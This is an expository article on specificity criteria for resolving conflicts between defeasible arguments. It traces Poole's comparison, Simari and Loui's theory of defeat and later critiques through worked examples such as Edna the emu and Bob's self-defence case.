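# Specificity criteria for comparing conflicting defeasible arguments

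## What is a defeasible argument, and why do conflicting ones need comparing?

In logic and artificial intelligence, a specificity criterion is a test for choosing between two arguments with incompatible conclusions. It selects the one based on more specific information. For example, if an animal is an emu, information about emus should override information about birds in general.

An argument is defeasible if its premises support its conclusion without guaranteeing it. Unlike a deductive conclusion, a defeasible one may have to be withdrawn when premises are added. For example, someone who learns that Tweety is a bird will conclude that Tweety flies, but will take this back on learning that Tweety is a penguin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* traces the study of such arguments back to Aristotle, who saw that in practical matters people rely on generalizations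 that hold only "for the most part". Researchers in artificial intelligence took up the subject in the 1960s, when they tried to represent everyday reasoning in a form that a computer could use.

### Two arguments about Edna

Poole (1985), in *On the Comparison of Theories*, worked with a small case that shows the whole difficulty. It has four parts:

- Edna is an emu.
- Emus are birds.
- Birds normally fly.
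- Emus normally do not fly.

"Edna is an emu" is a fact, meaning that it describes the case at hand and could have been otherwise. "Emus are birds" is a strict rule, meaning a rule with no exceptions, and it is also a general rule because it holds in every case under consideration. Poole distinguished facts from general rules by asking which suppositions are worth making. Someone using this example may well want to know what would follow if Edna were not an emu, but not what would follow if emus were not birds.

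The remaining two statements are defeasible rules, or defaults, which hold normally but may have exceptions. "Normally" here refers to what is typical, which differs from what is true in more than half of cases. *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning* (Reiter and Criscuolo, 1980) contrasts "most birds fly" with "most voters prefer Carter". Both describe a majority, but only the first also describes what a typical member of the kind is like, so nobody would assume that Maureen prefers Carter just because she is a voter.

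From these materials one can argue that Edna flies:

1. Edna is an emu (fact).
2. So Edna is a bird (by the general rule that emus are birds).
3. So Edna flies (by the default that birds fly).

One can also argue that she does not:

1. Edna is an emu (fact).
2. So Edna does not fly (by the default that emus do not fly).

We will call these the bird argument and the emu argument. In the formal literature, an argument is a set of instances of defaults that, together with the facts and general rules, yields a stated conclusion. An instance is a default applied to a particular individual, such as "if Edna is a bird, Edna flies". Strictly speaking, the bird argument contains only that instance, since both sides share the facts and general rules. Definitions differ slightly between papers. *Computing Generalized Specificity* (Stolzenburg, García and colleagues, 2003) also requires that an argument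 contain no superfluous defaults and that it not contradict the facts and general rules. *A Series of Revisions of David Poole’s Specificity* (Wirth and Stolzenburg) drops both requirements, which makes no difference in Edna's case.

"Edna is a bird" is an intermediate claim, a statement derived on the way from the facts to the conclusion. Here it follows from a strict rule, so anyone who accepts that Edna is an emu has to accept it too. Other intermediate claims can be less certain. In another of Poole's examples, university students are normally adults, adults are normally employed, and university students are normally not employed. The argument that Fred, a university student, has a job relies on the claim that he is an adult, which is itself only a presumption. The argument therefore contains two default instances and can fail at either.

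Two arguments conflict when their conclusions cannot both be true, given the facts and general rules. The conclusions about Edna contradict each other outright, but "John is a hawk" and "John is a pacifist" conflict only if there is a general rule that no hawk is a pacifist. An argument can also conflict with an intermediate claim of another, as an argument that Fred is still a minor would. Many arguments conflict with no others. Delgrande and Schaub, in *Compiling Specificity into Approaches to Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, add the default that birds have wings to a similar case about penguins. A penguin is an exceptional bird with respect to flying, but one still wants to conclude that it has wings. Likewise, whatever settles whether Edna flies should not affect the conclusion that she has wings.

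### Why logic does not choose

Each argument about Edna is consistent on its own. If we add "if Edna is a bird, Edna flies" to the fact and the general rule, the result entails that Edna flies. If we instead add "if Edna is an emu, Edna does not fly", the result entails that Edna does not fly. Adding both produces a contradiction. From this we can deduce that at least one of the default instances must be dropped, but not which one.

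If "emus do not fly" were a strict rule, the fact and the general rules would prove that Edna does not fly. The bird argument would contradict them, so no comparison would be necessary. Conflicting arguments need comparing only when both depend on defaults.

The problem came up early in default logic, which Raymond Reiter published in 1980. A default in his system allows a conclusion when its condition holds and the conclusion is consistent with everything else one believes. Applying defaults this way until no more apply produces a set of beliefs called an extension, and default logic treats any extension as an acceptable set of beliefs about the world. Edna's case has two extensions. In one she flies, and the default about emus cannot apply because its conclusion would be inconsistent with that belief. In the other she does not fly, and the default about birds cannot apply for the same reason.

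Reiter and Criscuolo described a case with the same structure, in which all Quebecois are Canadians, Canadians are typically native English speakers, and Quebecois typically are not. They considered the extension in which a Quebecois is a native English speaker clearly unacceptable, and removed it by rewriting the more general default. Rewritten the same way, the default about birds would be that if something is a bird, and it is consistent to suppose that it flies and is not an emu, we conclude that it flies. Edna is an emu, so only the default about emus applies to her.

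This works, but whoever maintains the rules has to find each troublesome interaction and mention it in the general default, so the default about birds grows with every flightless kind that gets a default of its own. Rewriting can also leave the set of defaults without an extension. A set in the original simple form always has at least one, but Reiter and Criscuolo showed that a set containing rewritten defaults may have none.

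A tidier remedy is to leave the defaults as they are and add a priority order that ranks "emus do not fly" above "birds fly". *Defeasible Logic Programming*, which describes a programming language built around arguments of this sort, lists several systems that resolve conflicts between rules in this way, including Nute's d-Prolog. But somebody still has to write the ranking. In the Edna case that seems unnecessary, because the rules already include the reason for preferring the emu default, which is that emus are a kind of bird. Specificity offers a way to derive the preference from the rules, with no outside ranking. Loui (1986) described a closely related aim, to order competing extensions using "mere implicit knowledge".

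### Counting links

The obvious way to derive a preference from the rules is to measure how far each conclusion lies from the individual. Designers of inheritance networks did this. These networks are diagrams whose links run from individuals to kinds, from kinds to wider kinds, and from kinds to properties. An individual inherits the properties along its paths. When paths led to opposite properties, systems such as Scott Fahlman's NETL preferred the shortest path. As Reiter and Criscuolo stated the rule, an individual has a property if some path leads to that property and no path of equal or shorter length leads to its negation.

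The rule gives the right answer for Edna. The path from Edna to emu to not flying has two links, and the path from Edna to emu to bird to flying has three.

A direct link from Edna to bird would be true but redundant, since it follows from what the network already contains. Adding it, however, creates a two-link path from Edna to bird to flying. This ties with the path to not flying, so the rule no longer yields a conclusion about flight. The result is worse in a slightly more detailed network that records flightlessness under ratites, the group of flightless birds to which emus belong. The correct path, from Edna to emu to ratite to not flying, then has three links. The redundant link still gives a two-link path to flying, so the rule gives the wrong conclusion that Edna flies.

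Reiter and Criscuolo found that the shortest-path rule can fail even without a redundant link. Suppose that Quakers are typically pacifists, Republicans are typically hawks, no hawk is a pacifist, and John is both a Quaker and a Republican. The path to "pacifist" has two links, while the path to "not a pacifist" has three because it passes through "hawk". The shortest-path rule therefore makes John a pacifist, although nothing in the case favours his Quakerism over his politics. Path length depends partly on how many steps the author used to write out each line of reasoning, so a criterion of specificity has to be less sensitive to it.

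### What would one need to know?

Poole instead compared the information on which each argument depends. This means setting aside what is actually known about Edna, keeping the general rules, and asking what one would need to know for each argument to reach its conclusion.

The emu argument requires knowing that Edna is an emu. The bird argument requires only knowing that she is a bird, which the general rule lets us conclude if we know she is an emu. A set of statements that suffices for an argument in this way is called an activation set of that argument. *The RatioLog Project* (2015), a report on research into rational reasoning, describes such a set as sufficient to activate the defeasible parts of a derivation without additional contingent facts, meaning further facts about the particular case.

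We need to exclude activation sets that yield an argument's conclusion without using its default, because they don't show what the argument depends on. For example, the bare statement "Edna does not fly" yields the conclusion of the emu argument by itself. Stolzenburg and colleagues call this requirement the non-triviality condition.

With that exclusion, anything that activates the emu argument also activates the bird argument, but "Edna is a bird" activates only the bird argument. The emu argument is therefore strictly more specific. Poole's criterion is a formal version of this comparison.

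The comparison must leave out the real facts because, as Wirth and Stolzenburg point out, including them would typically remove the differences between activation sets. Given that Edna is an emu, both arguments already go through, and there is nothing left to compare. Leaving the facts out also keeps the redundant link from affecting the result, since adding "Edna is a bird" to the facts changes the network but not what either argument requires. The comparison also handles John's case correctly. "John is a Quaker" activates only the argument for his pacifism and "John is a Republican" only the argument against it, so neither argument is more specific and neither is preferred.

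An argument can be more specific than another because it uses more of what is known, even if it doesn't involve a narrower kind of thing, as emus are a narrower kind than birds. In an example from Wirth and Stolzenburg, a guest staying with a grandmother and a noisy grandfather hears somebody come into the house. One default is that if somebody comes in, it is grandma, and another is that if somebody comes in noisily, it is grandpa. If the guest hears noise, the argument for grandpa is more specific because it uses two pieces of information, that somebody came in and that they were noisy, while the argument for grandma uses only the first.

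### When the facts or the rules change

Two examples in *Computing Generalized Specificity* suggest that specificity criteria do more than save a programmer the trouble of writing down an obvious ranking.

In one example, a default concludes that a thing with property q has property p, and a second default concludes that a thing with both q and s lacks p. Which argument is more specific depends on how we know that the thing has s. If there is a general rule that everything with q has s, the second default's condition requires no more information than the first's, and the two arguments are equally specific. If there is no such rule and s is recorded only as a fact about the individual, the second argument is strictly more specific. A programmer would be inclined to rank the second default higher because its condition is longer, but under a fixed ranking somebody would have to notice when the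 general rule was added or removed and revise the ranking, even though the defaults themselves had not changed.

The other example, which Stolzenburg and colleagues take from work by Dung and Son, concerns a change in the facts. Everyday terms replace its letters here. Students are normally adults, adults normally have jobs, people with jobs normally pay income tax, and students normally pay none. If we know only that Ann is a student, the argument that she pays no tax is more specific, because the argument that she does pay has to start from her being a student and infer that she is an adult and so has a job. If we then learn that Ann is a minor and has a job, we can no longer infer her job from her being a student. The argument that she pays tax now starts directly from her job, the argument that she doesn't starts from her studies, and neither piece of information includes the other. Dung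 and Son held that we should now draw neither conclusion. A fixed ranking of the student default above the job default would still lead us to conclude that she pays no tax.

A preference based only on the rules cannot take into account anything the rules leave out. Poole conceded that people may have domain-specific knowledge about which explanation is better, and that in some areas, such as learning from observations, one wants the most general theory rather than the most specific. Legal reasoning often ranks arguments by hierarchical and temporal considerations, which Stolzenburg and colleagues leave out of their criterion.

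Heuristic explanations of a neural network's output are defeasible in much the same way. Such an explanation estimates how often the network gives that output by computing some features and presuming the rest are unrelated. Two of these explanations can use different intermediate claims and reach different estimates. Could any specificity criterion determine which one to prefer?

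## How does Poole's criterion decide which argument is more specific?

Poole treated a default as a hypothesis that one is prepared to add to what one knows. A scientist explains an observation by finding hypotheses that fit the known facts and, together with them, imply the observation. Similarly, adding "if Edna is a bird, Edna flies" to the known facts explains why Edna would fly. Poole called a consistent set of such hypotheses a "theory", which corresponds to what later writers call an argument. The underlying logic is ordinary first-order logic, and a default differs from other statements only in that one may give it up.

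### The definition

Poole called the general rules necessary facts, which he wrote Fn, and the facts of the case at hand contingent facts, Fc. The comparison leaves out Fc and puts in its place a possible fact, Fp, which is a supposition about the case. Let D1 be the default instances in the first argument and g1 its conclusion, and let D2 and g2 be those of the second. The first argument is more general than the second if some possible fact meets all three of these conditions:

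1. Fp ∪ D1 ∪ Fn ⊨ g1
2. Fp ∪ D2 ∪ Fn ⊭ g2
3. Fp ∪ D2 ∪ Fn ⊭ g1

The sign ∪ combines sets of statements, ⊨ means "entails" and ⊭ means "does not entail". In words, we could suppose something about the case that would be enough for the first argument to reach its conclusion, but not enough for the second to reach either its own conclusion or the first's.

Poole then called argument A more specific than argument B if A is not more general than B. A is strictly more specific than B if, in addition, B is more general than A. These terms can mislead, because two arguments can each be more general than the other, or each more specific. Poole preferred an argument only when it was strictly more specific. Otherwise, the answer stays ambiguous.

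The third condition is Poole's version of the non-triviality condition, and it stops a conclusion from counting as its own support. Prakken (1991) pointed out in *A tool in modelling disagreement in law* that without this condition, one could always choose an argument's own conclusion as the possible fact. Each argument about Edna would then count as more general than the other, and the conflict would end in a tie. Poole prevented this by checking whether the rival's defaults could reach the same conclusion from the same possible fact. Simari and Loui later replaced this check with one that uses only the general rules.

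### Trying each possible fact about Edna

Edna's case is small enough to test completely. For each simple supposition about her, the table shows what follows about flight when we add the general rule that emus are birds and the default from one argument.

| Possible fact | With the emu default | With the bird default |
|---|---|---|
| Edna is an emu | she does not fly | she flies |
| Edna is a bird | nothing | she flies |
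| Edna does not fly | she does not fly | she does not fly |
| Edna flies | she flies | she flies |
| Edna is not an emu | nothing | nothing |
| Edna is not a bird | nothing | nothing |

Given only that Edna is a bird, the bird argument implies that she flies, while the emu default implies neither that she flies nor that she doesn't. All three conditions therefore hold, so the bird argument is more general.

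For the emu argument to be more general as well, some row would need "she does not fly" in the middle column and nothing in the last, and no row has this. If we suppose that Edna is an emu, the bird argument also reaches its conclusion, which violates the second condition. If we suppose that she does not fly, the third condition fails. Joining suppositions with "and" does not help, since any consistent combination that leads to "she does not fly" with the emu default must include one of these two. The emu argument is therefore strictly more specific, and Poole's criterion selects the conclusion that Edna does not fly.

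Poole's definition has a gap, however, because it does not restrict what kind of statement a possible fact may be. One possible fact is "Edna is an emu or she does not fly". With the emu default, she does not fly in either case, so the emu argument reaches its conclusion. With the bird default, either she is an emu that flies or she does not fly, so neither conclusion follows. The emu argument therefore also meets all three conditions for being more general. Each argument is now more general than the other, and the preference for the emu argument disappears.

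Poole wrote that only "Edna is an emu", "Edna does not fly" and statements implying one of them could activate the emu argument. He seems to have overlooked disjunctions, which are statements joined by "or". Wirth and Stolzenburg's restatement of the criterion avoids this problem by allowing only sets of simple statements and their negations as possible facts. Poole's conclusion about Edna holds under that restriction, which the examples below also use.

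### One default against a chain of two

The general rule in Edna's case guarantees that emus are birds. In the case of Fred, the university student, the corresponding link is a default, that students are normally adults. The other two defaults are that adults are normally employed and that students are normally not employed. The argument that Fred is unemployed uses one default, and the argument that he is employed uses two.

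If we know only that Fred is an adult, the two-default argument concludes that he is employed and the default about students does not apply, so the argument for employment is more general. To show the reverse, we would need a possible fact that activates only the argument for unemployment. "Fred is a student" activates both, because the argument for employment uses its first default to infer that he is an adult. "Fred is unemployed" fails the third condition. The argument for unemployment is therefore strictly more specific, which agrees with the intuition that we have more explicit knowledge about students than about adults in general.

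Poole observed that the result is the same if "students are adults" is a strict rule. It changes if "adults are employed" is strict, because supposing that Fred is an adult then proves that he is employed whichever argument's defaults we add. The third condition therefore rules out this supposition, and neither argument is more general. This is reasonable because if every adult has a job, an unemployed person cannot be an adult, so the defaults "students are adults" and "students are unemployed" are incompatible presumptions about the same group.

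### When neither side wins

In Poole's version of the Quaker case, the argument that Dick is not a pacifist uses the claim that Republicans are normally pro-defence. As in John's case, each argument has a possible fact that activates it but not the other. In Poole's terms, each is therefore more general than the other, so he preferred neither.

This leaves open what to believe about Dick. In a later paper, *Explanation and Prediction*, Poole considered several policies for such cases, using a variant in which Republicans are normally hawks and Quakers normally doves. One could adopt either side at will, withhold belief from both, or treat the conflict as an error that whoever wrote the defaults ought to fix. He favoured a fourth policy, to predict whatever holds on both sides. Both hawks and doves are normally politically motivated, so we can conclude that Dick is politically motivated without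 knowing which he is. Only hawks normally support the Star Wars missile-defence programme, so we draw no conclusion about whether he supports it.

### Why Poole did not count steps

Poole wanted a semantic criterion, defined by what follows from what, so that people could understand and justify it independently of any particular program. He wanted to avoid a rule that the shorter argument wins, which Fred's case might suggest, partly because redundant links cause problems for the shortest-path rule.

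A definition in terms of entailment avoids this problem. It ignores redundant facts about Edna, along with her other contingent facts. Adding a general rule that the existing rules already entail doesn't change the consequences of any possible fact. The definition also works for the network that records flightlessness under ratites. "Edna is a ratite" activates both arguments, while "Edna is a bird" activates only the argument that she flies. The conclusion that she does not fly therefore wins, even though its path is longer than the one through the redundant link.

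David Touretzky had already proposed inferential distance, a better measure for inheritance networks. It treats one kind as more specific than another if the network contains an inheritance path of any length from the first to the second. Poole regarded his criterion as giving a semantics for this measure, since membership in the wider kind is the possible fact that makes the other argument more general. But his criterion also covers defaults and facts that no network of simple links can express.

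Poole's method is more general than counting links, but it is harder to compute. It needs a theorem prover to find the arguments, check that they are consistent with the facts, and compare them. The consistency check is undecidable in general, so no program can be guaranteed to finish it for every set of statements. For simple hierarchies, a program can avoid most of this work by looking up the entailments it needs.

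### Defaults that run backwards

Poole's defaults are ordinary conditional statements, so they can also be used in contraposed form. "If Tweety is a bird, Tweety flies" is logically equivalent to "if Tweety does not fly, Tweety is not a bird". Someone who learns that Tweety does not fly can therefore use the default to conclude that Tweety is not a bird. Reiter's defaults cannot be used this way, because they are rules of inference that lead only from condition to conclusion. Poole noted this difference but did not treat it as a defect.

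Prakken thought it was serious, at least in law. In his example, someone who kills is normally guilty, someone who kills in self-defence is normally not guilty, and someone who defends himself against an attacker normally acts in self-defence. Bob killed an attacker while defending himself. If we compare the arguments about guilt directly, the one for Bob's innocence is strictly more specific, as it should be.

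But contraposition also produces an argument that Bob did not act in self-defence: he killed, so he is guilty, and if he had acted in self-defence, he would not be guilty. This conflicts with the argument that he did act in self-defence, and neither is more specific by Poole's criterion, because "Bob killed him" activates only the argument against self-defence and "Bob was defending himself" activates only the argument for it. If a winning argument has to rest on intermediate claims that also win, the argument for Bob's innocence then fails, because it relies on the claim of self-defence.

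Prakken replied that lawyers do not argue this way, because they apply a legal rule only from its condition to its conclusion. Even if a court had found Bob guilty, he might still have acted in self-defence, since some further rule could have defeated the one in his favour. Poole had by then offered a way to block contraposition for selected defaults, but Prakken objected to leaving this as a choice for each default and rebuilt the comparison on Reiter's logic instead. His objection is persuasive for legal rules, but it concerns the logic used to express the defaults, and his version still compares arguments by trying possible facts.

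### Two good arguments that combine badly

Poole reported a case in which his criterion gives what he called a "seemingly unintuitive" answer. He used letters as symbols, but the case can also be described with two students. Suppose that Fred and Gina are both university students and share a household. If neither is employed, the household has no earner, and if both are employed, it has two. The defaults about students and adults are the same as before.

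The argument that Fred is unemployed is strictly more specific than the argument that he is employed, and the same is true for Gina. One would therefore expect the combined argument that the household has no earner to beat the combined argument that it has two.

The argument for two earners is indeed more general, since it applies if we suppose only that Fred and Gina are adults. Unfortunately, the argument for no earner is also more general. Suppose that Fred is a student and Gina is unemployed:

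- With the defaults of the no-earner argument, Fred is unemployed too, so the household has no earner.
- With the defaults of the two-earner argument, Fred is an adult and therefore employed. Gina's unemployment prevents the conclusion that there are two earners, and Fred's job prevents the conclusion that there are none.

This satisfies all three conditions, so neither combined argument is strictly more specific and Poole's criterion leaves the household's income undecided.

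The possible fact already establishes half of the conclusion, since Gina's unemployment is assumed and only Fred's has to be derived from a default. The third condition doesn't exclude this possible fact, because it excludes only those that yield the whole conclusion without the argument's own defaults. Poole considered requiring the possible fact to be compatible with the argument's defaults but saw that this would not help, because Gina's being unemployed is compatible with the default that students are unemployed.

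Wirth and Stolzenburg obtain the same result in a logic without contraposition, so contraposition is not the cause. They also discovered that Poole's relation is not transitive, and they treat both problems as faults to be repaired. Without transitivity, one argument can be more specific than a second, and the second more specific than a third, without the first being more specific than the third.

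### Preferences without a conflict

The three conditions do not require g1 and g2 to be incompatible. Poole presented this as an advantage and illustrated it with an example about an emu farm. Animals at the farm are normally emus, emus are birds, birds normally fly, and emus normally run. Randy is at the farm. One argument supports the conclusion that he runs and another supports the conclusion that he flies, and both conclusions could be true.

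"Randy is a bird" activates only the argument that he flies. "Randy is an emu" and "Randy is at the emu farm" activate both that argument and the argument that he runs. Under Poole's criterion, the argument that he runs is therefore more specific and takes precedence.

The result depends on the wording of the third condition. Poole's encoding includes an unconditional default, which he named "soothsaying", that lets one say whatever answer one has found. Suppose that "runs" is already an answer for Randy. Both arguments contain the soothsaying default, so either one then leads to saying that he runs, and Poole's third condition excludes the supposition. Under the later condition, the supposition would count because the general rules alone do not lead to saying that he runs, and neither answer would be preferable.

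Yves Moinard objected to preferences of this kind in a 1990 workshop paper. According to Dung and Son's *An argument-based approach to reasoning with specificity* (2001), he argued that Poole's definition creates unnecessary priorities, which can arise even when the defaults are consistent with one another.

Poole's criterion can rank one argument as more specific than another even when their conclusions are compatible. For example, if we add the default that birds have wings, we can compare the argument that Edna has wings with the argument that she does not fly. "Edna is a bird" activates only the first argument, while "Edna is an emu" activates both, so the argument that she does not fly is strictly more specific. Someone who rejected every argument that lost a comparison would have to give up the conclusion that Edna has wings.

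The seriousness of the objection depends on how the preference is used. At the emu farm, the speaker wants a single answer, and the one based on the more specific information is the sensible one to give. When the task is to decide what to believe, there is no reason to discard either of two compatible conclusions. Dung and Son build this into their definition, which lets one default take priority over another only if the general rules make the two defaults' conclusions incompatible.

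## How did Simari and Loui turn the comparison into a theory of defeat?

Poole's criterion compares two arguments at a time. That is enough for the Edna example, but a larger set of rules can yield dozens of arguments, many of which will conflict with an intermediate claim of another argument instead of its conclusion. An argument that loses to a second one may also need reconsidering if the second loses to a third. Deciding what to believe then requires a theory of defeat, which determines which arguments are acceptable given all the conflicts.

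In *A mathematical treatment of defeasible reasoning and its implementation* (1992), Simari and Loui built a theory of defeat by combining Poole's comparison with the philosopher John Pollock's work on warrant. Roughly, a conclusion is warranted if some argument for it survives every counterargument that can be constructed from the available information. Parsons and Cohen, in *On the relationship between DeLP and ASPIC+*, trace the method for finding warranted conclusions to Guillermo Simari's 1989 doctoral thesis.

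### What came from Loui and Pollock

The idea of resolving conflicts through a competition between arguments comes from Loui's 1987 paper *Defeat Among Arguments*, which *Defeat Among Arguments II* (Loui, 1989) later updated. *A Presumptive System of Defeasible Inference* (Loui, 1986) had already worked out a system of this kind in detail. In that system, an argument can beat another by using more of the evidence, by having a more specific condition in its last step, by taking a more direct route, or by having intermediate claims that win their own conflicts. Using more of the evidence overrides the other three criteria.

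Loui noted that in simple cases Poole's comparison also favours more evidence, more specific conditions and more direct routes. Poole's and Loui's systems differ over longer arguments. Suppose the guest who hears somebody come in noisily also knows that grandma normally brings cake and grandpa normally does not. The argument for cake goes through grandma and the argument against it goes through grandpa. "It is grandma" activates only the first argument and "it is grandpa" only the second (they may have come in together), so the two tie under Poole's criterion. Loui's system predicts no cake, because the argument through grandpa starts from more evidence. Simari and Loui replaced Loui's list of criteria with Poole's single comparison, so the arguments tie in their theory too.

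Loui also wrote defaults as rules in a separate language from the facts, and no default follows from another. This blocks the contraposed defaults that Prakken objected to. Simari and Loui's defaults also allow inference only from condition to conclusion.

Pollock distinguished rebutting defeaters, which are reasons for denying a conclusion, from undercutting defeaters, which break the connection between a reason and its conclusion without supporting the opposite conclusion. For example, if an object looks red but is under a red light, its appearance is no longer a reason to think it is red, though it may still be red. Simari and Loui's theory deals only with rebutting defeaters, since an attacking argument must have a conclusion that contradicts something in the argument it attacks. The theory also uses Pollock's procedure for settling conflicts level by level.

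### Which suppositions count

Simari and Loui changed one of Poole's three conditions. As before, let D1 and D2 be the default instances in two arguments, g1 and g2 their conclusions, Fn the general rules, and Fp a supposition about the case. As Wirth and Stolzenburg restate the 1992 definition, the first argument is more specific than the second if every Fp that meets the first two of these conditions also meets the third:

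1. Fp ∪ D1 ∪ Fn ⊢ g1
2. Fp ∪ Fn ⊬ g1
3. Fp ∪ D2 ∪ Fn ⊢ g2

The sign ⊢ means "derives" and ⊬ means "does not derive". Each Fp is a set of simple statements or their negations, derivable from the actual facts using all the rules, including defaults that belong to neither argument.

The second condition is the standard form of the non-triviality condition. It uses only the general rules, whereas Poole used the rival's defaults, D2. The change makes no difference in the Edna example, because both versions exclude "Edna does not fly" and keep "Edna is an emu".

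Under the new condition, the suppositions relevant to an argument no longer depend on its opponent. Wirth and Stolzenburg consider this more appropriate if specificity is to work like a measure, much as an object's length does not depend on what one compares it with. They also wrote that they had not met an example in which the change affects the result. But it does affect an example that Stolzenburg and colleagues had published earlier for another purpose. Here is a simplified version in everyday terms. Mia is a foreign-born student with a parent who is a citizen, and the rules are:

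- Adult citizens can vote (a general rule).
- Students are normally adults.
- Foreign-born adults normally cannot vote.
- Foreign-born adults with a citizen parent normally can vote.
- People with a citizen parent are normally citizens.

Two arguments both infer that Mia is an adult. One then uses her birthplace and her parent to conclude that she can vote, while the other uses only her birthplace and concludes that she cannot. The first ought to win, since it takes her parent into account.

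Now suppose only that Mia is a student and a citizen. The first argument's default about students makes her an adult, and the general rule then implies that she can vote. The second argument does not reach its conclusion, because we have not supposed that she is foreign-born. Poole's condition excludes this supposition, because the second argument contains the same default about students and so also implies that she can vote. The first argument is therefore strictly more specific. Simari and Loui's condition allows the supposition, because the general rules alone do not make a student an adult. Neither argument is then more specific, so neither is preferred. Poole's wording gives the better answer in this case.

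### Equally specific arguments

Two arguments can each be more specific than the other, for example when the general rules make their conditions equivalent. Simari and Loui defined an equivalence between arguments that covers only some of these ties. Arguments equivalent in their sense are always equally specific. They grouped equivalent arguments into classes and claimed to prove that specificity orders the classes.

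Simari and Loui stated a lemma that their specificity comparison is transitive, as an order must be, but Wirth and Stolzenburg later refuted it. The definition of defeat does not depend on the lemma, because it only requires comparing two arguments directly.

### Attacking an argument in the middle

Simari and Loui require an argument to be consistent with the facts and general rules and to contain no superfluous defaults. Because of the consistency requirement, nothing can defeat an argument that uses no defaults. Any counterargument would contradict something that the facts and general rules prove, so it would fail this requirement and would not qualify as an argument.

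This protection comes from the definition of an argument, not from the comparison. Wirth and Stolzenburg describe a case in which a thirsty person should have a drink according to a general rule and a beer according to a default. The two arguments are equally specific, although one would expect the argument for a drink to rank higher because it needs no default. This is harmless as long as the comparison is used only to settle conflicts, because a beer is a drink and so the two conclusions don't conflict.

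A subargument is a part of an argument's defaults that supports its own conclusion, such as an intermediate claim. In Stolzenburg and colleagues' version, a counterargument attacks an argument at a particular claim if its conclusion contradicts that claim, given the facts and general rules. It defeats the whole argument if it is strictly more specific than the subargument for that claim. The comparison excludes anything the argument goes on to infer from the claim.

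To see the effect, suppose that employed people can normally get a mortgage and unemployed people normally cannot. Fred is a university student, and the earlier defaults about students and adults still apply. There are two arguments about his mortgage:

- Fred is a student, so he is an adult, so he is employed, so he can get a mortgage.
- Fred is a student, so he is unemployed, so he cannot get a mortgage.

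Neither argument as a whole is more specific than the other, because "Fred is employed" activates only the first and "Fred is unemployed" activates only the second. But the argument that Fred is unemployed also attacks the first argument at the claim that he is employed. We already know that it is strictly more specific than the subargument for that claim, so it defeats the first argument. Nothing defeats the second argument, so the theory implies that Fred cannot get a mortgage.

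Loui had used a case of this form to show where his system and Poole's disagreed. Poole's criterion left the final conclusion undecided, while Loui's system drew it because the intermediate claim had already defeated its rival. Simari and Loui's theory reaches Loui's answer by applying Poole's comparison at the point where the arguments first conflict.

### Restoring a defeated argument

A counterargument may itself lose to another argument, so one round of comparisons is not enough. Simari and Loui go through the arguments in levels and give each argument two roles: to interfere with conflicting arguments and to support its own conclusion.

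At level 0, every argument can both support its conclusion and interfere with other arguments. At each later level, an argument can interfere unless some argument that could interfere at the previous level defeats it. The condition for supporting a conclusion is stricter, because no argument that could interfere at the previous level may attack the supporting argument, whether or not the attacker is more specific. The theory accepts a conclusion if, from some level onward, the same argument can support it at every level.

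The stricter test handles ties. Neither argument about Dick's pacifism defeats the other, so both can always interfere. Each therefore prevents the other from supporting its conclusion, and the theory accepts neither.

Prakken's example of Bob, who killed an attacker while defending himself, shows how a defeated argument can be reinstated. We can add that Bob provoked the attack and that someone who defends himself against an attack he provoked normally does not act in self-defence. The table shows which arguments can interfere at each level.

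| Argument | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 onward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob killed, so he is guilty | yes | no | yes |
| Bob acted in self-defence, so he is not guilty | yes | no | no |
| Bob provoked the attack, so he did not act in self-defence | yes | yes | yes |

At level 1, the argument for innocence defeats the argument for guilt because, as before, it is strictly more specific. Also at level 1, the argument from provocation defeats the argument for innocence at its intermediate claim of self-defence. The argument for innocence therefore can no longer interfere at level 2, and the argument for guilt returns. No argument that can still interfere attacks it, so the conclusion under the theory is that Bob is guilty.

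Some conflicts never settle because two arguments defeat each other. Suppose that e normally implies a and f normally implies c, but that a and f together normally imply not-c, and c and e together normally imply not-a. Given e and f, the argument for not-c defeats the argument for not-a at its intermediate claim c, and the argument for not-a defeats the argument for not-c at its intermediate claim a. Both arguments drop out at level 1, return at level 2, and keep alternating. Neither remains a supporting argument, so the theory accepts neither conclusion. Simari and Loui proved that the search for justified conclusions still terminates. With finitely many arguments, the levels must eventually settle or repeat, because each level depends only on the one before.

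An argument is reinstated when all of its defeaters have themselves been defeated. Bodanza and Alessio (2017), in *Rethinking specificity in defeasible reasoning and its effect in argument reinstatement*, found that when specificity relates the arguments in a chain of attacks, reinstating one that is not among the most specific can produce what they call "fallacious justifications".

For example, Dana is a senior public defender. Lawyers normally earn over $100,000, public defenders normally earn under $60,000, and senior public defenders normally earn over $60,000. The argument that Dana earns under $60,000 because she is a public defender defeats the argument that she earns over $100,000 because she is a lawyer. The argument that she earns over $60,000 because she is a senior public defender then defeats the public defender argument, which reinstates the lawyer argument. The lawyer argument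 does not conflict with the seniority argument, since anyone who earns over $100,000 also earns over $60,000. The theory therefore justifies the conclusion that Dana earns over $100,000, although the default about senior public defenders does not support that conclusion.

In Bob's case, the argument from provocation shows that the exception for self-defence does not apply, so it makes sense to go back to the general rule about killing. Dana's seniority shows only that she is not a typical public defender, not that she is a typical lawyer, but the levels treat both kinds of defeat alike. *Justification and Defeat* (Pollock, 1994) presented further cases that existing theories, including Pollock's own, tended to handle incorrectly, and proposed a way to deal with them.

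### The pruning lemma

Taken literally, the definition of specificity requires checking every possible set of suppositions. In Mia's case, the facts and rules yield seven simple statements: the three facts about her, plus the statements that she is an adult, that she is a citizen, that she can vote and that she cannot. These form 128 sets, and each additional statement doubles the number. Simari and Loui offered two lemmas to reduce the search. For their implementation, they also limited the language to Horn clauses, rules that infer a single statement from one or more conditions that must all hold.

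Some savings are safe. If a small set of suppositions activates both arguments, adding more suppositions will not stop it from doing so. Wirth and Stolzenburg accordingly note that it is enough to check minimal activation sets, from which one cannot remove anything. The argument that Mia can vote has only three that satisfy the non-triviality condition:

- She is a student and a citizen.
- She is an adult, foreign-born, and has a citizen parent.
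- She is a student, foreign-born, and has a citizen parent.

To find these sets, a program has to look beyond the general rules and the defaults in the two arguments, because Mia's citizenship follows only from a default that neither argument uses. A program that ignored that default would miss the first set and report that the argument for voting is strictly more specific, which is false under Simari and Loui's definition. Ignoring it gives the more intuitive answer about Mia but computes a different relation from the one Simari and Loui defined. Stolzenburg and colleagues also concluded from their version of the example that such defaults must be considered.

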